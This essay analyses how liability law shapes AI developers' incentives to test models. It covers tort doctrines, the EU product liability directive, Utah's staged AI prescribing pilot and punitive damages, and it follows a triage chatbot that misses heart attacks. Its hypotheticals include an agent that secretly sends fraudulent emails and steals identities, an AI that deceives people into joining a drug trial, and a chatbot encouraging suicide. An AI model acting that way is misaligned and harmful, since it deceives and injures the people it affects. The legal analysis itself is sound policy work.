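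Developers have other reasons to test, since a safer model sells better and American courts treat sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. But lawsuits also give them a reason not to test. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a test result can help a plaintiff prove what caused the injury and what the company knew. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan thinks it is probably stronger for AI companies, because American regulators can demand tests from makers of chemicals and cars but not from developers of general-purpose models.

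The way a developer releases a model can also leave victims without evidence. If a criminal carries out a cyberattack with a model that anyone can download, the victims may be unable to prove which model it was, whereas using a model through an API leaves logs. As Ramakrishnan notes, releasing a model for download is therefore both riskier and harder to connect to the harm.

### Requiring a test

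The obvious remedy is to make testing compulsory, as the EU's AI Act does for models with systemic risk. In the example, the expected penalty for skipping the test has to exceed $4 million, the average cost of testing and dealing with the result. A regulator that catches half the offenders would need a fine of more than $8 million.

Even then, the developer could choose a weak test. Suppose a weak test costs the same $1 million but finds only one flaw in ten. The developer then has a 3% chance of finding something it must fix, so testing and fixing together cost $1.3 million on average. The table shows how liability changes the choice.

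| Rule | No test | Weak test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays only for flaws it knows about | $0 | $1.3 million | $4 million |
| Developer pays for all harm | $6 million | $6.7 million | $4 million |
| Developer pays for half of the harm | $3 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Developer pays for half of the harm, doubled if it did not test thoroughly | $6 million | $6.7 million | $4 million |

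The last row resembles an option that Ramakrishnan suggests to legislators. A developer that injures someone would owe extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. The extra damages make up for what the developer avoids paying to victims who never sue.

Outside testers' independence is hard to achieve. They currently depend on developers for access to models, and many used to work for those developers and may still own shares in them. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, and rules on conflicts of interest could reduce the problem of personal and financial ties.

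Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to rely mainly on liability, doubts that regulators can choose the right tests. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that companies have an incentive to meet a specific requirement but little reason to exceed it. Publishing a list of test questions creates a further problem because, as Rane notes, developers train models on nearly everything on the searchable internet, including public tests.

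Regulators could avoid some of this by specifying what to measure and letting an outside tester keep the questions secret. For example, they might require developers to disclose the failure rate for patients who have a heart attack without chest pain, but not publish the patient cases used in the test. Such tests still cover only dangers somebody has thought of, so a duty to test works best alongside liability for harms the tests miss.

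### Putting the burden on the developer

Another approach is to let a developer stay ignorant but make it lose any dispute that its ignorance leaves unresolved. Rane would pair the presumption that AI behaves unpredictably with a second one, that nobody should use AI for decisions with a significant possibility of harming people. A developer could rebut them with evidence such as:

- a published analysis of how the system behaves and fails;
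- independent tests on a representative sample of real uses;
- data and code that let others check the results;
- a review whenever someone proposes a use for which the system was not originally tested.

The developer in the clinic case would have struggled with the last item, because it had stated in its own documentation that it had not validated the model for triage.

The presumption about unpredictability could help developers avoid liability, because negligence law generally excuses people from harm that nobody could have foreseen. A developer could agree that its chatbot was unpredictable and argue that it therefore owed the patient nothing. Rane tries to prevent this by calling AI behaviour "foreseeably unforeseeable". That works only if foreseeing the kind of failure is enough, as Anat Lior argued. A court adopting the presumption would need to say so explicitly.

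Rane also expects companies to disclose dangers in the hope of lenient treatment. A self-driving car company might disclose that it had done little testing around pedestrians, and a city could then keep the company's cars off crowded streets. The disclosure is useful if the city acts on it, but it would be unfair to reduce what the company owes an injured pedestrian because of a report she had no reason to read.

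The Future of Life Institute's model bill on frontier AI uses more familiar legal tools. A court deciding whether a model is defective would have to consider whether the developer's testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. This includes whether the developer ran safety tests for any high-risk field where it could foresee people using the model, and ran new tests after significant changes. The bill treats harmful outputs as the model's product "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen". It also bars the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

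Developers would have to keep test results, logs of the model's behaviour and incident reports for at least six years after release. They would also have to record decisions to release a model despite risks they had identified. If a developer couldn't produce the relevant records, the court could assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case (an "adverse inference"). The court could also draw this inference against a company that never tested its model, because the company would have no results to produce.

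The bill leaves developers unsure how much testing is enough. As with warnings, a lawyer can always think of one more test after an accident, and the bill allows a court to find a model defective even if its developer followed the state of the art. Judges could limit this hindsight by asking the plaintiff to name the missing test, estimate its cost and show what it would have found, all of which the clinic's patient could do.

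The bill requires no tests before release. Its rules on testing and records matter only if someone sues, or if a developer takes precautions because it expects a lawsuit.

### Approving uses in stages

Lawmakers could instead ban specified uses of an AI system until a regulator has seen evidence that it is safe enough for those uses, much as the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. A developer that wanted to sell a triage chatbot would then have to investigate how it handles triage.

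In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) objects that approval requires regulators to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks while experts disagree about how large the risks are. He adds that approval gives a company little reason to keep improving a product afterwards. He cites nuclear power, which he considers about as safe as wind and solar, though strict American rules have almost entirely stopped its growth.

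These are good reasons not to require approval for every use of a general-purpose model, but they are weaker for a short list of dangerous uses. People who disagree about whether AI threatens civilisation could still agree on how many heart attacks a triage system should be allowed to miss compared with a nurse.

Utah is trying a form of approval that gathers much of the evidence during use. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Human supervision decreases in three stages:

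1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. A physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. A physician then checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, the physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician notices. In the third, the mistake may go unnoticed unless the prescription is in the sample or the patient complains. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, a fault affecting one prescription in 100 would have an 18% chance of appearing in any given week's sample.

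By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for a short list of acne creams, but samples this small would be far from enough for triage. If one conversation in 1,000 involved a heart attack without chest pain, there would be a 61% chance that the first 500 included none. The clinic chain would have needed targeted tests before launch and close supervision afterwards.

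Staged release could still have helped the patient. If she had used the chatbot while a nurse was approving each reply, the nurse might have sent her to hospital.

A system could pass the first two stages with one version of its model and then run almost unsupervised with another. The safest rule would return it to the first stage after every significant update, but a system whose model changes every few weeks might never leave that stage. A regulator could allow a shorter first stage if the new version passed the same targeted tests as the old one.

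### Monitoring, updating and withdrawing

A duty to monitor a product after release can cover dangers that nobody predicted, because monitoring can reveal them from what has happened. The Future of Life Institute's bill would have courts consider whether a developer monitored its model, accepted reports of harm or near-harm, investigated promptly, and had a process for fixing or withdrawing a faulty model. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

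The drawback is that somebody may have to get hurt before anyone learns of the problem. Even then, one deployer may see too few cases to recognise a pattern. Suppose the clinic chain's chatbot talks to 50 patients a year who are having a heart attack without chest pain, and it misses the heart attack in 2% of them. The chain will see about one missed heart attack a year, which its managers could easily put down to bad luck. A developer with 200 such customers could learn of about 200 a year, but only if the customers report them.

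Each clinic could report how many people the chatbot had told to stay at home and how many of them were in hospital two days later, so the developer wouldn't need to read patients' conversations. A sudden difference in these figures between two versions of the model would be a reason to investigate, although a change in the patients could also cause it.

Withdrawing a system as soon as the developer finds a fault is not always safest. Clinics may have no spare nurses to answer the questions it was handling, and a hurried repair may introduce new mistakes. A deployer could instead return to an earlier version or put a nurse back in charge of every reply, as in the first stage of Utah's pilot. These options work only if the developer keeps the earlier version available and the clinic has enough nurses on call.

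### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes closest to making developers pay for harm they never looked for. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and may have to use older national law until the country adopts the new rules.

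The directive covers software, and its introductory text treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance explains. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release, but not whether the developer knew of the defect. In the earlier example, a developer that skipped the test would therefore face the $6 million cost, not $0.

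The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
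- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take measures to protect trade secrets.

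The clinic's patient could use a disclosure order to get the developer's records of missed heart attacks. But if the developer never tested for the problem, it would have no test results to disclose, and the presumption about withheld evidence would probably not apply. Her case isn't an obvious malfunction either, because doctors sometimes miss the same kind of heart attack. She would do better to rely on the last presumption, with support from an expert who had tested the chatbot.

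The directive also covers software that changes after it is sold. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence does not apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The directive doesn't require updates, but it makes a developer liable if the lack of one causes harm.

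Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that runs its model through an API clearly has control. It is less clear whether a developer has control over a model that users have downloaded, because the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

If a company still controls a product after releasing it, the defence for undiscoverable defects also takes account of what could be discovered after release. Suppose researchers showed in 2028 that models of a certain type overlook unusual heart attacks. A developer that released such a model in 2027 and was still running it in 2029 could hardly rely on the fact that nobody knew of the defect in 2027.

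This defence leaves the victim to bear the loss when the danger really was unknowable. The argument for it is that making developers pay for dangers no test could have found would not improve their testing. But liability might make them more careful about releasing a system they don't understand. The clinic chatbot's weakness was discoverable, so the defence would not cover it.

If the clinic chain had caused the problem by telling the chatbot to spare patients needless visits, the developer could argue that it had only supplied a component and that the fault lay in the chain's design. The patient could still claim from the chain, which would count as the chatbot's manufacturer, and the chain couldn't reduce what it owed her by blaming the developer.

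The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by faulty software has no claim under it. A company is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. That could exclude accidents during testing, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

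The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault under national law, which can cover more kinds of harm. The European Commission withdrew it in October 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law that would also cover testing and development.

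Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the July amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the fines that enforce it don't compensate the rejected job applicant or the victim of a failed experiment.

### Strict liability or a broader duty of care

American law already holds some people strictly liable, meaning they must pay for harm even if they took reasonable care to avoid it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of using dynamite near other people and keeping a pet tiger, two uncommon activities that remain dangerous even when done with care. Weil would apply the same rule to developing frontier AI.

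Weil's main complaint about negligence law is that courts ask too narrow a question. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to likewise ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have released the system at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it followed those practices, so it has a reason to invent precautions that no court would have thought to require.

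A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, Senate Bill 358, takes a narrower approach. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if:

- the agent's conduct would have been a tort, meaning a wrong for which the victim can sue, if a human had done it;
- neither the user nor a company that had modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct.

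Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can reach further than Weil allows. A court can hold that it was careless to release a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In its answer to the Raines' suit, for instance, OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly.

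Ramakrishnan is also concerned that strict liability would discourage developers from building useful models, because a developer pays for the harm its model causes but can't charge everyone who benefits from it. Weil answers that governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of leaving injured people to bear the cost. That is fairer to the injured, but it requires governments to choose the right projects and fund them adequately.

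Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law rather than a move to strict liability. The first would broaden developers' duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable care not to release systems that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. At present, a developer usually has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent may have no claim against anyone.

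The second change is a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, which builds on an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". When a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. Similarly, if a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Under either version, a careful developer could still avoid liability, which it could not do under strict liability.

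This would help plaintiffs who can't afford experts or can't find any willing to testify against the industry. It would also spare them a long search through the developer's records before a jury could hear their case. One drawback is that fewer of those records might become public, although plaintiffs seeking punitive damages would still want evidence of what the company knew.

The clinic's patient would gain less from the doctrine than the families suing over suicides. The advice to rest was wrong, but giving it would not have been a crime, and a competent nurse might have given the same advice by phone. Strict liability would let the patient avoid the comparison with a nurse, but a court might not consider a triage chatbot abnormally dangerous, since most of its conversations put nobody at risk. Neither proposal is really designed for a system that usually gives good advice and occasionally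 makes a mistake a person might make.

The patient would also have to show that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. Weil argues that this is a serious obstacle in negligence cases, because nobody can trace how one more test would have changed a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when a whole group of plaintiffs would otherwise fail. The patient may not need much of this leniency, since targeted tests would almost certainly have revealed the weakness. But she would still have to persuade the court that the developer or the clinic chain would have acted on the result.

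### Harm too large to pay for

Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking more harm than it could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Negligence law gives it some reason to do so, because a jury might excuse a company that had been careful.

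Weil would solve the problem with punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each participant would therefore receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, and the developer would in effect pay for a catastrophe that did not happen.

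However, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness. The right award also depends on estimating the chance accurately. If the true chance was 0.02%, each participant should have received $2 million. Weil accepts that such estimates are hard but points out that a regulator has to make them too, before anything has gone wrong.

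Weil would also make developers of dangerous models buy liability insurance, with more coverage required as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. An insurer would then have to accept the risk before a model could be released, unless the developer's investors set aside enough money to cover it. This would give developers another reason to test their models, because an insurer could charge more for one with no safety record.

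Even with these changes, Weil expects liability to fail in some situations. If no small accident comes before a catastrophe, courts have no near miss to punish. They also can't easily compensate people for political disinformation, or for harm caused when a rival hurries in response to a company's published model. Other countries may ignore American judgments. Weil would use other rules to cover these cases but still rely mainly on liability.

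In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now believes that they are appearing and that the law must require developers to investigate their models and empower independent experts to check the work. He thinks liability alone can make matters worse because it discourages companies from investigating. A company that already owes more than it can pay may also take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

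In the clinic case, the patient may never discover why the chatbot told her to stay at home. This is a bigger problem than insolvency, since a large developer could easily compensate one patient. A duty to test whether the chatbot misses heart attacks would protect people like her even if none of them ever sued.
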